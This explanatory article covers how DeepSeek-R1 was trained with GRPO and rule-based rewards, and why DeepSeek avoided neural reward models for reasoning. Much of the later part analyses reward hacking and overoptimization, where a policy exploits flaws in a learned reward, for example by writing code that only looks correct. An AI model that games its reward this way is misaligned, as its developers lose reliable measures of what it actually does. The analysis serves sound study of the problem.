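# Why DeepSeek-R1 avoided neural reward models for reasoning, and where it still used them

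## How DeepSeek-R1 was trained and what rewarded it

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, China, released in January 2025. It writes out a long chain of reasoning before answering questions in mathematics, programming and logic. Anyone can download it, along with a precursor called R1-Zero. DeepSeek built both models by further training DeepSeek-V3-Base, a network with 671 billion parameters that it had trained to predict the next piece of text in web pages and books.

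Most of the difference between R1 and that starting point came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and is trained on the scores its answers receive. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and a long supplement under the same title (DeepSeek-AI Team, 2025) gives the details. Simple computer programs scored the answers to reasoning problems. DeepSeek chose not to use a second neural network as the scorer for these problems, although that was common practice, but it did use two such networks for other kinds of question at the very end of R1's training.

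### Reinforcement learning on a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same question therefore gets different answers on different runs, some better than others.

Reinforcement learning uses the variation among a model's answers to the same question. The model being trained, called the policy, answers a question several times, and something outside the policy gives each answer a numerical score, called the reward. The training software then adjusts the model's weights so that the tokens in high-scoring answers become slightly more probable and the tokens in low-scoring answers slightly less. Each update is a training step. The updated policy then produces new answers, and the cycle repeats. R1-Zero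 was trained for 10,400 steps.

The older alternative is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. Someone has to supply those examples, whereas reinforcement learning only needs a way to recognize a good answer. The DeepSeek-AI Team also objected that solutions written by people often leave out the checking and second thoughts that went into them, so a model that imitates the solutions may never acquire those habits. Without examples, however, the policy learns only what is rewarded. If the reward scores bad answers highly, training makes those answers more likely.

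### Scoring an answer against its siblings

The algorithm needs a baseline, an estimate of how well the policy usually does on a question, because how much a reward of 1 means depends on the question's difficulty. Nearly every attempt at an easy question earns that reward, but a single success in sixteen attempts at a hard one should count for much more.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm, gets its baseline from a value model, an extra network that predicts the eventual reward from the text so far. That network is usually about as large as the policy, which is expensive, and its job is awkward for long reasoning, since the policy may contradict on page five what it wrote on page one. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), an earlier project on a much smaller model, DeepSeek introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops the value model. GRPO samples a group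 of answers to the same question and compares each with the rest. The result is the answer's advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Here r_i is the reward of answer i, G is the number of answers in the group, and std is the standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

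If the policy gives 16 answers to a problem and 4 are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. If only one of the 16 were right, its advantage would be about +3.87, so right answers are reinforced more strongly when they are rare. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean, and the rewards for that question don't change the policy.

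The advantage then enters the quantity that training maximizes. In the version that Guo and colleagues give, with ρ_i for the probability of answer i under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it, that quantity is the average over many questions of

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

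The clipping removes the incentive to keep raising an answer's probability once ρ_i has passed a ceiling. The last term penalizes KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from that of a reference model. DeepSeek kept both limits loose. In R1's first reinforcement learning stage, ε was 10, so the ceiling only mattered once an answer had become eleven times as likely as before. The penalty's weight β was 0.001, compared with 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty only limited drift from a recent version of the policy. The stated purpose was to let the policy explore over thousands of steps while keeping training stable.

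GRPO's advantages over PPO seem to be mostly that it needs fewer computing resources and is easier to use. When the DeepSeek-AI Team compared the two on MATH, a set of competition problems, using a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with one of its settings at the default value, but came close after careful tuning.

GRPO removes the value model, which only predicts the reward, but it still needs a reward model or some other source of reward. For *DeepSeekMath*, DeepSeek trained a neural reward model with 7 billion parameters, ran GRPO against its scores on about 144,000 questions, and raised accuracy on MATH from 46.8% to 51.7%. So DeepSeek had already made a learned reward work for mathematics, on a small scale, a year before R1, and GRPO did not require it to drop neural reward models for reasoning.

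### Rules and reward models

A rule-based reward is a score that a fixed program computes. R1-Zero's had two parts. The accuracy reward depends on whether the answer is correct. For a mathematics problem the policy must put its final answer in a set format, such as inside a box, and a program compares it with the reference answer: 1 for a match, 0 otherwise. For a programming contest problem, a compiler and a suite of test cases take the place of the answer key. The format reward goes to responses that enclose their reasoning between two prescribed tags. Guo and colleagues added the two with equal weight. (Once all sixteen answers in a group use the tags, the format reward raises every score by the same amount and cancels out of the advantage, leaving accuracy to do the work.)

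The program does not evaluate the reasoning, so a solution that reaches the right number by luck earns as much as a sound one. DeepSeek chose this deliberately to leave the policy free to find its own methods. The choice also limits training to problems whose answers a program can check. The DeepSeek-AI Team list 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming contest problems, 8,000 bug-fixing tasks, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. They left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine.

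A neural reward model is a network trained to score responses. An outcome reward model scores the final answer, and a process reward model scores each intermediate step. A preference reward model learns from judgments about which of several responses is better, or whether a response is acceptable, so it can score responses that have no answer key, such as essays or advice.

Preference models come from the usual recipe for turning a raw language model into an assistant, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set it out in three steps, which they applied to OpenAI's GPT-3:

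1. Contractors wrote demonstrations of good responses, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them.
2. Contractors ranked several of the model's outputs for the same prompt. The researchers trained a reward model to predict which output a contractor would prefer.
3. The researchers ran PPO with the reward model's output as the reward.

Much of the method's appeal is that the third step needs no human labels. Rankings for about 33,000 prompts were enough to train a scorer that could then grade any number of new responses. Contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. But step 3 trains the policy to maximize predicted human approval, and the predictions have errors. Practitioners knew this, and *DeepSeekMath* describes the KL penalty in PPO as the standard way to limit overoptimization,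 which means training against an imperfect reward past the point where true quality starts to fall.

When GRPO uses a right-or-wrong reward, sixteen equally correct answers get the same score, so the policy doesn't change. A neural reward model almost never gives exactly equal scores. If it scores sixteen equally good answers between 0.70 and 0.71, GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes these gaps typically as large as those between right and wrong answers. The policy then moves toward the answers the reward model scored slightly higher.

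Guo and colleagues used neither outcome nor process reward models for reasoning tasks. They argued that such models can be exploited in large-scale training, and that retraining them takes computing power and complicates the pipeline.

### From R1-Zero to R1

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by running GRPO on V3-Base with only rule-based rewards, skipping supervised fine-tuning. At each step, the model generated 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or 512 answers in total. Over the run, its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew longer, and it increasingly rechecked its own work. But its output was unpleasant to read because it mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of reasoning. Training only on reasoning problems had also left it weak at writing and open-ended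 questions.

R1 was DeepSeek's attempt to keep the reasoning and fix the rest, and it took four stages.

For cold-start fine-tuning, DeepSeek collected several thousand worked solutions in a readable, conversational style. It started with R1-Zero's solutions and kept those with correct answers. Human annotators rewrote some of them, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. Fine-tuning V3-Base on this set produced a checkpoint (a saved intermediate version) called Dev1, which followed instructions far better than R1-Zero but reasoned worse, scoring 59.0% on AIME.

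The **first reinforcement learning stage** repeated the R1-Zero method from the new starting point and added a rule-based reward equal to the share of words in the chain of reasoning that belong to the target language. DeepSeek accepted a slight loss of performance from this reward to make the text readable. The resulting checkpoint, Dev2, scored 74.0% on AIME.

**Rejection sampling and fine-tuning.** In rejection sampling, a model answers each question several times and only the good answers are kept, here as examples for further training. DeepSeek used this method to collect reasoning examples from the first stage's checkpoint. It sorted many of the answers with rules. For some questions that rules could not settle, it used its earlier chat model, DeepSeek-V3, to judge whether the response agreed with the reference answer. Adding about 178,000 general examples, such as writing and factual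 questions, brought the set to 804,745 samples. DeepSeek then went back to V3-Base and fine-tuned it on the whole set to produce Dev3.

In the second reinforcement learning stage, DeepSeek trained Dev3 for another 1,700 steps. Rules again scored answers to the reasoning problems. DeepSeek added general prompts only in the last 400 steps, along with two preference reward models to score helpfulness and safety. The resulting model, R1, scored 79.8% on AIME.

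| Stage | Starting model | Result | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero: reinforcement learning | V3-Base | R1-Zero | Rules |
| R1: cold-start fine-tuning | V3-Base | Dev1 | None (imitation of examples) |
| R1: first reinforcement learning stage | Dev1 | Dev2 | Rules, including language consistency |
| R1: rejection sampling and fine-tuning | V3-Base | Dev3 | None (rules and DeepSeek-V3 as judge select the examples) |
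| R1: second reinforcement learning stage | Dev3 | R1 | Rules throughout; preference reward models as well in the last 400 steps |

### What DeepSeek published, and when

DeepSeek described R1 in a preprint in January 2025. Guo and colleagues published the peer-reviewed paper and its supplement in *Nature* on 17 September 2025, and DeepSeek added much of the new material to the preprint in January 2026. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, R1 was probably the first major language model to go through peer review, and the team responded to the referees' comments by clarifying technical details, including the kinds of data it had used.

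DeepSeek's first preprint disclosed that reward models scored the general prompts in the last stage of training. It also explained that the helpfulness score covered only the final summary of a response, while the harmlessness score covered the reasoning as well. But it described the stage in a single paragraph. The *Nature* version, published eight months later, added the number of steps, the sizes of the reward models' training sets and a warning about running the stage for longer. Until then, outside researchers who copied the method knew that R1 was trained with a learned reward at the end, but had no way of telling how briefly.

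## What DeepSeek refused to use, and what it kept

DeepSeek explained why it avoided neural reward models in several places during 2025, and the explanations differ in what they cover and how strong their claims are. The first version of its preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), explains the choice only for R1-Zero. In *Nature*, Guo and colleagues applied the explanation to reasoning tasks in general. The main worry in both is reward hacking, in which the policy raises its reward by exploiting flaws in the reward without doing what its designers wanted.

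| Source | What the claim covers | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1*, on R1-Zero's rewards | Neural reward models for R1-Zero | "may suffer from reward hacking" |
| Guo and colleagues, on reward design | Neural reward models for reasoning tasks | "susceptible to reward hacking during large-scale RL" |
| Guo and colleagues, on limitations | Any reward that a model assigns | "more susceptible to exploitation as training progresses" |
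| *DeepSeek-R1* and the *Nature* supplement | Process reward models | "inevitably leads to reward hacking" |

The change of scope doesn't alter the claim about R1-Zero, which trained only on reasoning problems. Saying that R1 as a whole used no neural reward models would have been false, because it used two at the end of its training. The *Nature* wording avoids this error by limiting the claim to reasoning tasks.

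The differences in strength matter more. "May suffer" is a weak claim, because it only means that reward hacking can happen. It would still be true if somebody trained a policy against a neural reward model for 10,000 steps without trouble.

"Susceptible" describes a general weakness that appears during large-scale training. One trouble-free run wouldn't refute that, but a string of them at R1's scale would. Guo and colleagues say the claim rests on their own observation, but the one example they show involves the helpfulness reward model. They show no comparable run with a reward model for mathematics or code, so for reasoning a reader has to take the observation on trust or argue by analogy with the helpfulness example.

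DeepSeek claims that using a process reward model "inevitably" leads to reward hacking, so a single such model that held up through long training would refute it. DeepSeek cites 2022 work on overoptimization by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in support, but its own DeepSeekMath project had come close to a counterexample. Small policies trained there on step-by-step scores did better than policies that received one score per answer. If "inevitably" means "sooner or later", a short successful run doesn't contradict the claim, but the claim then gives no idea how soon the problem will appear, which anyone planning a training run would need to know. It is hard to believe that DeepSeek meant the word literally, since it also opens its discussion of failed attempts by saying that these failures don't show the methods to be incapable of producing good reasoning models.

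The wording in the limitations section is probably the best guide to DeepSeek's view, because it ties the risk of reward hacking to the length of training. A risk that grows with training would explain why DeepSeek used a learned reward for only 400 steps at the end of R1's training. If hacking merely "may" happen, there is no particular reason to stop that soon, and if it were inevitable at any length, there would be no reason to use a learned reward at all. Guo and colleagues likewise say that where they had no reliable reward, they relied on supervised data from human annotators and ran reinforcement learning for only hundreds of steps.

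### Process reward models and guided search

DeepSeek tried process reward models early in R1's development and later listed them among its unsuccessful attempts. These models score a solution step by step, but Guo and colleagues found it hard to define a step in general reasoning. For example, R1-Zero often writes a wrong line and then goes back to fix it, and that line could count as a bad step or as part of a good one. Each step also has to be labeled right or wrong. Labels from another model may not be good enough, and people can't produce them at the scale required. DeepSeek's other objection, that the reward model leads to reward hacking and takes a lot of resources to retrain, applies to any neural reward model. DeepSeek acknowledged that a process reward model is good at reranking, which means picking the best of several finished responses, and that it can help guide a search through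 possible solutions. Neither use requires changing the policy's weights, so the policy doesn't learn to exploit the reward model. In large-scale reinforcement learning, however, DeepSeek found the benefit small compared with the extra computation.

DeepSeek also tried training with Monte Carlo tree search, the method made famous by the Go program AlphaGo. The program explores many possible continuations and uses a value model, another kind of learned scorer, to decide which to explore further. DeepSeek divided answers into parts, searched for solutions with a pre-trained value model, trained both the policy and the value model on the results, and repeated the process. But text offers vastly more continuations than a chess position does, and when DeepSeek capped the search to keep it manageable, the policy could get stuck on solutions that were only locally good. A more basic problem than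 reward hacking was that it was hard to train a value model to judge partial answers accurately, and without an accurate one the cycle did not keep improving the policy.

### Cases near the line

DeepSeek's refusal applies to neural reward models, but the company uses "reward model" for almost anything that returns a score. *DeepSeek-R1* calls the check for reasoning tags a "format reward model", and Guo and colleagues still refer to a "rule-based reward model" in *Nature*. Fixed programs computed both of R1-Zero's rewards, so the term "accuracy reward model" doesn't mean that DeepSeek broke its own rule.

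A language model helped write the tests for some of the programming problems. For its cold-start data, DeepSeek collected 5,151 problems from the contest site Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder, neither of which publishes its test cases. According to the supplement by Guo and colleagues, DeepSeek prompted an earlier chat model, DeepSeek-V2.5, to write Python programs that generate test inputs, including some large enough to make inefficient solutions run out of time. DeepSeek first used correct submissions to find and discard invalid tests, then selected sets of the remaining tests that exposed the flaws in incorrect submissions.

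A neural network, V2.5, helped write the tests, but the score comes from running the code. V2.5 never receives the answer being tested, and its tests have already separated correct programs from incorrect ones among real submissions. An incorrect program can still pass if the tests have a gap, but it must produce the right output on every test, and confident comments in the code don't affect the result.

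DeepSeek came closest to the neural reward models it avoided for reasoning when it used DeepSeek-V3 as a judge to select reasoning examples for fine-tuning. In an example prompt in the supplement, V3 received the question, the reference answer and the response, and had to write an analysis followed by a verdict of correct or incorrect. The prompt defines a correct response as one that agrees with the reference in both its reasoning and its conclusion, so V3 had a broader task than a program that only compares final answers. DeepSeek calls V3 in this role a generative reward model, a term for a language model that writes out an assessment before giving its verdict.

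This use differs from what DeepSeek refused in two ways. First, DeepSeek gave V3 the correct answer, which made the task closer to comparison than to independent grading. Second, DeepSeek used V3's verdicts to choose a fixed set of examples, so no policy spent thousands of steps adapting to them. Any responses V3 wrongly accepted were only added to the fine-tuning set, whereas using its verdicts as the reward in reinforcement learning would have taught the policy to produce more of them.

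Of the two differences, the reference answer seems to matter more to DeepSeek. Guo and colleagues name two approaches that they found robust against reward hacking: rule-based rewards, and language models that check a response against a known answer. They make this point about the reward signal used in training, which suggests that they would accept such a judge inside the reinforcement learning loop as well. They add that it works particularly well when the answer is a phrase or a single sentence, and that it carries over poorly to long-form writing and open-ended questions, where correctness is partly a matter of opinion. (A judge with a reference answer is still a neural network, and it has weaknesses of its own.)

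V3's performance as a judge without reference answers suggests why they are useful. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the model's results on RewardBench, a benchmark in which a judge picks the better of two responses. V3 scored 84.3% on the reasoning part, and 89.2% with a majority of six votes, which was competitive with the best models of the time. But a policy trained against the single-vote judge would receive the wrong verdict in roughly one comparison out of six, even before it learned to exploit the judge's errors. DeepSeek did not report a matching figure for V3 with reference answers, so this evidence is only suggestive.

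DeepSeek refused only to train the policy's reasoning on a learned score that wasn't checked against ground truth at the moment of scoring. This was much narrower than a ban on neural networks. DeepSeek's earlier reward models for mathematics and code had also been trained on ground truth, but they scored new answers without access to it.

### What DeepSeek had done before

A year earlier, DeepSeekMath had described the reward function in reinforcement learning as usually being a neural reward model. DeepSeek trained its own on labels that came from checking final answers, and tried retraining it as the policy changed. DeepSeekMath also listed better process reward models among the important directions for future work, but DeepSeek-R1 described them as a failed attempt.

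DeepSeek chose a neural reward model for its June 2024 coding model, even though a rule-based reward was available. *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes reinforcement learning on about 40,000 mathematics and coding prompts with GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek had also used for its general model, DeepSeek-V2. Every coding prompt came with test cases, so a compiler could have supplied the reward directly.

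Zhu and colleagues decided against using the compiler's raw verdicts as the reward. Some prompts had only a few tests, which didn't cover everything a correct program had to do, so passing them was noisy evidence that a program was correct. Instead, they trained a reward model on the verdicts and used its scores, arguing that these were more robust and generalized better. On two in-house sets of LeetCode programming problems, training with the reward model clearly beat training with the raw verdicts, and they used it in all their later experiments.

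This is almost R1's argument in reverse, with the rule as the unreliable scorer and the network as the robust one. A network could plausibly improve on the verdicts it learned from by using patterns from other problems to fill gaps in one problem's tests. Suppose a problem has three tests, none of which includes an empty list. A program that crashes on empty lists passes all three, so the compiler gives it full marks. A reward model trained on thousands of other programs and their verdicts may have learned that code of this kind often fails, and may give it a lower score. The drawback is that the model's score depends on what a program looks like, so a policy can learn to write code that only looks correct.

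DeepSeek never explains why it changed its mind about code. One likely reason is that its tests improved. Guo and colleagues describe the hidden tests for R1's contest problems as comprehensive, covering speed as well as correctness. The filtering of the cold-start tests also addresses the weakness that Zhu and colleagues had complained about. If the tests are good enough, a reward model has less to add. R1 also needed long training, and DeepSeek had come to think that a learned reward gets less safe the longer training goes on.

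Later work suggests that the 2024 result depended on having the right reward model. *CodeScaler* (2026) used GRPO on 24,000 coding problems to compare pass-or-fail rewards from running the tests with three learned rewards. The researchers' own model, CodeScaler, beat the tests, but a general-purpose reward model and an existing one for code did not. The researchers credit CodeScaler's training data, which came from verified problems, and measures that stabilized training, including syntax-aware code extraction. So Zhu and colleagues' preference was defensible, but a team that used an existing reward model would probably have done no better than with the tests.

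Most of the new approach was in place by December 2024, a month before R1's release. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, DeepSeek says it used rules wherever it could because they are "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". It still trained a reward model from fine-tuned checkpoints of V3. This model checked whether responses matched the reference answer when there was one in free-form text, and scored responses without a reference when the question had no definite answer, as in creative writing. Its training examples included the reasoning behind each score as well as the score, which DeepSeek said helped reduce the risk of reward hacking on some tasks.

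For V3, DeepSeek had used a neural judge with a reference answer as part of the reinforcement learning reward. For R1's reasoning problems, it dropped that judge and kept only problems that a program could grade. This was a smaller change than the one it had made between its coding model and V3. Work on V3 and R1 also overlapped, since DeepSeek used an internal version of R1 to generate reasoning examples for V3. DeepSeek's preference for rules in V3 may have come from the early work on R1.

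### What the choice left out

A rule-based reward needs a definite answer to compare. For R1's mathematics questions, the answer was a number, an expression such as x² + 3x − 2, or an equation. Software can often detect that two answers are equal even when they are written differently. For the cold-start data, DeepSeek used SymPy, an algebra library, to parse and compare answers.

A proof has no final answer of this kind, because the problem states the conclusion in advance and every attempt can end with it. A good proof differs from a bad one only in its steps, which the accuracy reward doesn't evaluate, and two correct proofs may not share a single line. This makes proofs hard to mark, so Guo and colleagues left them out.

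DeepSeek could have used a neural network to grade the proofs, but a reference proof is a much weaker guide than a reference number because a correct attempt may take a completely different route. The network would have had to evaluate the argument largely on its own, and DeepSeek was trying to avoid that kind of reward. DeepSeek could also have had the policy write proofs in a formal language, in which a program called a proof assistant can check every step. It had used such feedback in 2024 to train a separate model, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5. This reward would have been rule-based, but it works only for proofs in formal code, and R1's training questions were all in Chinese or English.

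The questions DeepSeek kept also had to be mechanically checkable. The science questions offered four to eight options, and the logic puzzles taken from the web were also multiple choice, so that assessment would be objective. The drawback is that a policy guessing at random on a four-option question earns the full accuracy reward a quarter of the time.

DeepSeek did little large-scale reinforcement learning on software engineering because evaluation took so long that it slowed training. Tests can check a repair to a real program, as they did for R1's bug-fixing tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, R1 resolved 49.2% of the issues, compared with 42.0% for V3. This gain was modest compared with the one on AIME, where R1 more than doubled V3's score of 39.2%.

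## The first reason: long training exploits a learned reward

DeepSeek's first reason for avoiding neural reward models on reasoning tasks is that long training exploits them. It never sets out the mechanism in full, but the argument is familiar from earlier work on learned rewards, and it has four steps:

1. A reward model scores answers accurately only when they resemble the answers in its training data.
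2. Reinforcement learning moves the policy toward answers that the reward model scores too highly.
3. The longer training lasts, the further the policy moves.
4. So large-scale training ends in reward hacking.

The first three claims describe tendencies, but the conclusion depends on how strong those tendencies are. All three claims can be true without training exploiting the reward model, if the model stays reliable over a wide range of answers and the training run covers only a small part of that range.

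### Accuracy near the training data

A reward model learns from a finite sample of answers, often written by an early version of the policy, and picks up whatever features go along with quality in that sample. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which DeepSeek cites, gives the example of length. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to reward length everywhere, even when the extra words no longer help. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had seen this in other experiments, where trained policies wrote very long answers to questions that called for short ones. A reward model for mathematics might learn to reward tidy algebra or a confident last line in the same way.

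One objection is that reward models do generalize. A model that scored only its training examples correctly would be useless, and DeepSeek relied on generalization in 2024, when its coding reward model worked better than the compiler verdicts it was trained on. Mathematics is also a favorable case because, while human preference labels are expensive, an answer key can be used to label millions of solutions at almost no cost, including solutions from strong policies.

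Gao and colleagues found partial support for this objection. They tested reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and the larger ones held up better when a policy trained against them. More data also helped, but only beyond about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, the reward models barely beat chance. A developer can therefore widen the range in which a reward model is reliable, but it is hard to know how wide that range has become. An ordinary held-out test draws its answers from the same sources as the training data, so it measures accuracy where the reward model was already likely to be accurate.

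### Selecting for errors

Suppose a reward model's score is an answer's true quality plus some error. The answers with the highest scores will tend to be good ones, but they will also tend to be ones where the error was positive. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more probable, so it selects for quality and error together. If the two are independent and normally distributed, the share of any rise in the score that reflects real quality is

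$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

If the variance of the error is a quarter of the variance of the quality, 80% of each measured gain is real, and that share falls to half when the two variances are equal.

This formula supports the second step of the argument, but it also provides the best objection to drawing DeepSeek's conclusion from it. Under the formula, the policy moves toward overrated answers, but its true quality keeps rising, even though the score exaggerates the progress. Gao and colleagues did observe true quality falling, and they inferred that simple random error of this kind could not be the whole explanation. They mainly attributed the falls to answers unlike anything in the training data, for which the link between score and quality weakens.

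*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) clarifies the condition for a reversal by mathematically analyzing an idealized reward model, which gives each response its expected true reward given the available comparisons. If the comparisons provide no information about a response, it gets an average score, so training does not favor it. Any policy trained on these scores has an average true reward equal to its average score. Further optimization therefore never lowers the true reward, though it eventually stops raising it.

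Reversals therefore happen only when the reward model gives unfamiliar answers high scores instead of middling ones. Standard training doesn't prevent this, because the network outputs a score for any text, and nothing in its training data corrects a high score for text the data don't cover.

The policy also has to produce those answers by chance, because it learns only from text it has produced. A longer run gives it more chances to do so, apart from any effect of drift. Suppose the policy writes a certain exploit once per million answers. At 512 answers per step, a run of 100 steps has about a 5% chance of sampling it. R1-Zero's run produced about 5.3 million answers, so at a constant rate it would have sampled the exploit about five times. One occurrence is probably not enough to make the exploit common, but an answer that scores far above the other fifteen in its group gets the largest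 advantage GRPO can give, and each reinforcement makes the next occurrence more likely.

### How far the policy moves

Gao and colleagues measure how far a policy has moved from its starting point using d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy, because the square root behaves more like an ordinary distance. In their reinforcement learning runs without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

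Picking the best of several finished answers moves the output much less. For the best of n answers, the divergence is

$$\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

which comes to 1.8 nats for the best of 16 and only about 10 for the best of 60,000. This may help explain why DeepSeek found process reward models useful for reranking answers but not for large-scale reinforcement learning. Reranking always starts from the same policy, whereas each step of reinforcement learning starts from wherever the last one ended.

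A large distance doesn't necessarily mean damage, though, because a policy that is learning to solve hard problems ought to move far from one that can't. Gao and colleagues also warn against using KL divergence to compare different optimization methods, because some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting any reward, while a small, well-targeted change can alter its behavior substantially.

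A developer could also keep the policy close to its starting point with a stronger KL penalty. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty made no measurable difference to the true reward at any given distance from the start. It only made the policy settle at a shorter distance, which had much the same effect as stopping early. They caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. If the result holds in general, a penalty can limit how far the policy moves without making the reward model reliable at greater distances.

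### The overoptimization law

Measuring where "too far" begins requires knowing the true quality of a policy's answers throughout training, and collecting that many human judgments is very expensive. Instead of human judgments, Gao and colleagues used the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the "gold" model, as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90% of the labels. They then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy to maximize a proxy's score and tracked how the gold model scored the policy's answers.

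The gold score rose, peaked and fell, even as the proxy score went on climbing. For reinforcement learning, one formula described the curves well:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d)$$

R is the gain in gold score over the starting policy, measured in standard deviations of the gold score. The constant a determines how much the policy gains early on, and b determines how quickly the gains run out. The value of a was nearly the same for proxies of different sizes, while b was smaller for larger proxies.

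To find the peak, take the derivative and set it to zero:

$$R'(d) = a - b - b\ln d = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^* = e^{a/b - 1}$$

The gain at the peak is b times d*. The gain is back to zero when ln d = a/b, which is always e, or about 2.72, times the peak distance. Taking a = 1 and b = 0.5 purely for illustration gives these values:

| Distance d | KL divergence (nats) | True gain R |
|---|---|---|
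| 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 2.00 | 4.0 | 1.31 |
| 2.72 (peak) | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| 4.00 | 16.0 | 1.23 |
| 5.00 | 25.0 | 0.98 |
| 7.39 | 54.6 | 0.00 |
| 10.00 | 100.0 | −1.51 |

The curve is fairly flat around its peak, so training slightly past it does little harm. But if distance grows in proportion to training steps, a run that peaks at step 1,000 will have lost all its gains by about step 2,700.

The law is also the best argument against the claim that long training must end badly. The position of the peak depends exponentially on a/b, so a moderately better reward model can be safe for much longer. If b falls from 0.5 to 0.25 in the example, the peak moves from d = 2.72 to d = 20.1 and the best achievable gain rises from 1.36 to 5.02. Every run still has a peak, but a good enough reward model could put it beyond the end of any run a company would want to pay for. On this reading, "susceptible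 to reward hacking during large-scale RL" is a claim about the particular reward models DeepSeek could build or had tried.

### How far the law can be trusted

The experiment was synthetic. The gold model was a neural network of the same family as the proxies, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that correlations between reward models might make their results a poor guide to real settings. The experiment also leaves out any gap between what people say they prefer and what they want, which matters less for mathematics, where the answer key is close to the truth. But the training prompts were general instructions of the kind used for OpenAI's early assistants, so the law applies to mathematical reasoning only by analogy.

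The models were also small. The largest policy had 6 billion parameters, about a hundredth of R1-Zero's 671 billion. Size didn't seem to matter much within this range, since policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance. But the researchers thought their policies were too weak to actively manipulate a reward model, and warned that the trends might no longer hold once policies could. In that case, the law would be too optimistic for a model like R1-Zero.

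Gao and colleagues chose the formula because it fitted, without deriving it. They note that it probably fails close to the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. They did test a related formula for best-of-n selection, d(a − bd). After they fitted it to results for up to 1,000 answers, it predicted the results for up to 60,000 well.

Later work suggests that the rise and fall also occurs with *direct alignment* methods, which train a policy on preference data without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula describes how often GPT-4 prefers such a policy's answers, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Removing the reward network doesn't help if the policy still learns from the same limited set of judgments. R1-Zero's reward differed in a more important way, because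 each new answer was checked against an answer key or a test suite.

Gao and colleagues couldn't find a simple rule for how the amount of training data affects the curve. Aouad and colleagues propose that the best achievable gain grows with the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. To test the part about data, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of the logarithm explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the exact form remains uncertain. Growth in proportion to the number of comparisons explained only 57.1%.

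The two better formulas both grow slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500 but raises the square root of its logarithm by only about 40%. This weakens the hope that easily obtained labels from answer keys would make a mathematics reward model safe for long training. However, Aouad and colleagues studied preference comparisons and trained no policies. They picked from or reweighted a fixed set of answers, so their results don't cover the new kinds of answer that a policy might discover over thousands of steps.

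### Why R1-Zero was an extreme case

R1-Zero's training run would give a policy more opportunity than most to exploit a flawed reward. It lasted 10,400 steps, or 1.6 passes through the training questions, and its KL penalty had a weight of only 0.001. At the peak of the example curve, where the divergence is 7.4 nats, this penalty would subtract about 0.007 from an objective whose advantages are typically around 1.

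DeepSeek replaced the reference model every 400 steps, which divided the run into 26 stretches. Each replacement reset the penalty to zero, so after the first stretch the penalty no longer discouraged the policy from moving away from V3-Base.

Suppose a policy trained on the learned reward in the example curve moves a distance of 1 in each stretch, always in the same direction so that the distances add up. It would pass the peak at d = 2.72 during the third stretch, around step 1,100, and lose the whole gain by about step 3,000, with more than 7,000 steps left to run. These numbers are invented, and a good reward model might have a peak several times further out. But at this pace the policy would end at a distance of 26, which is beyond even the peak at 20.1 of the much better reward model in the earlier example.

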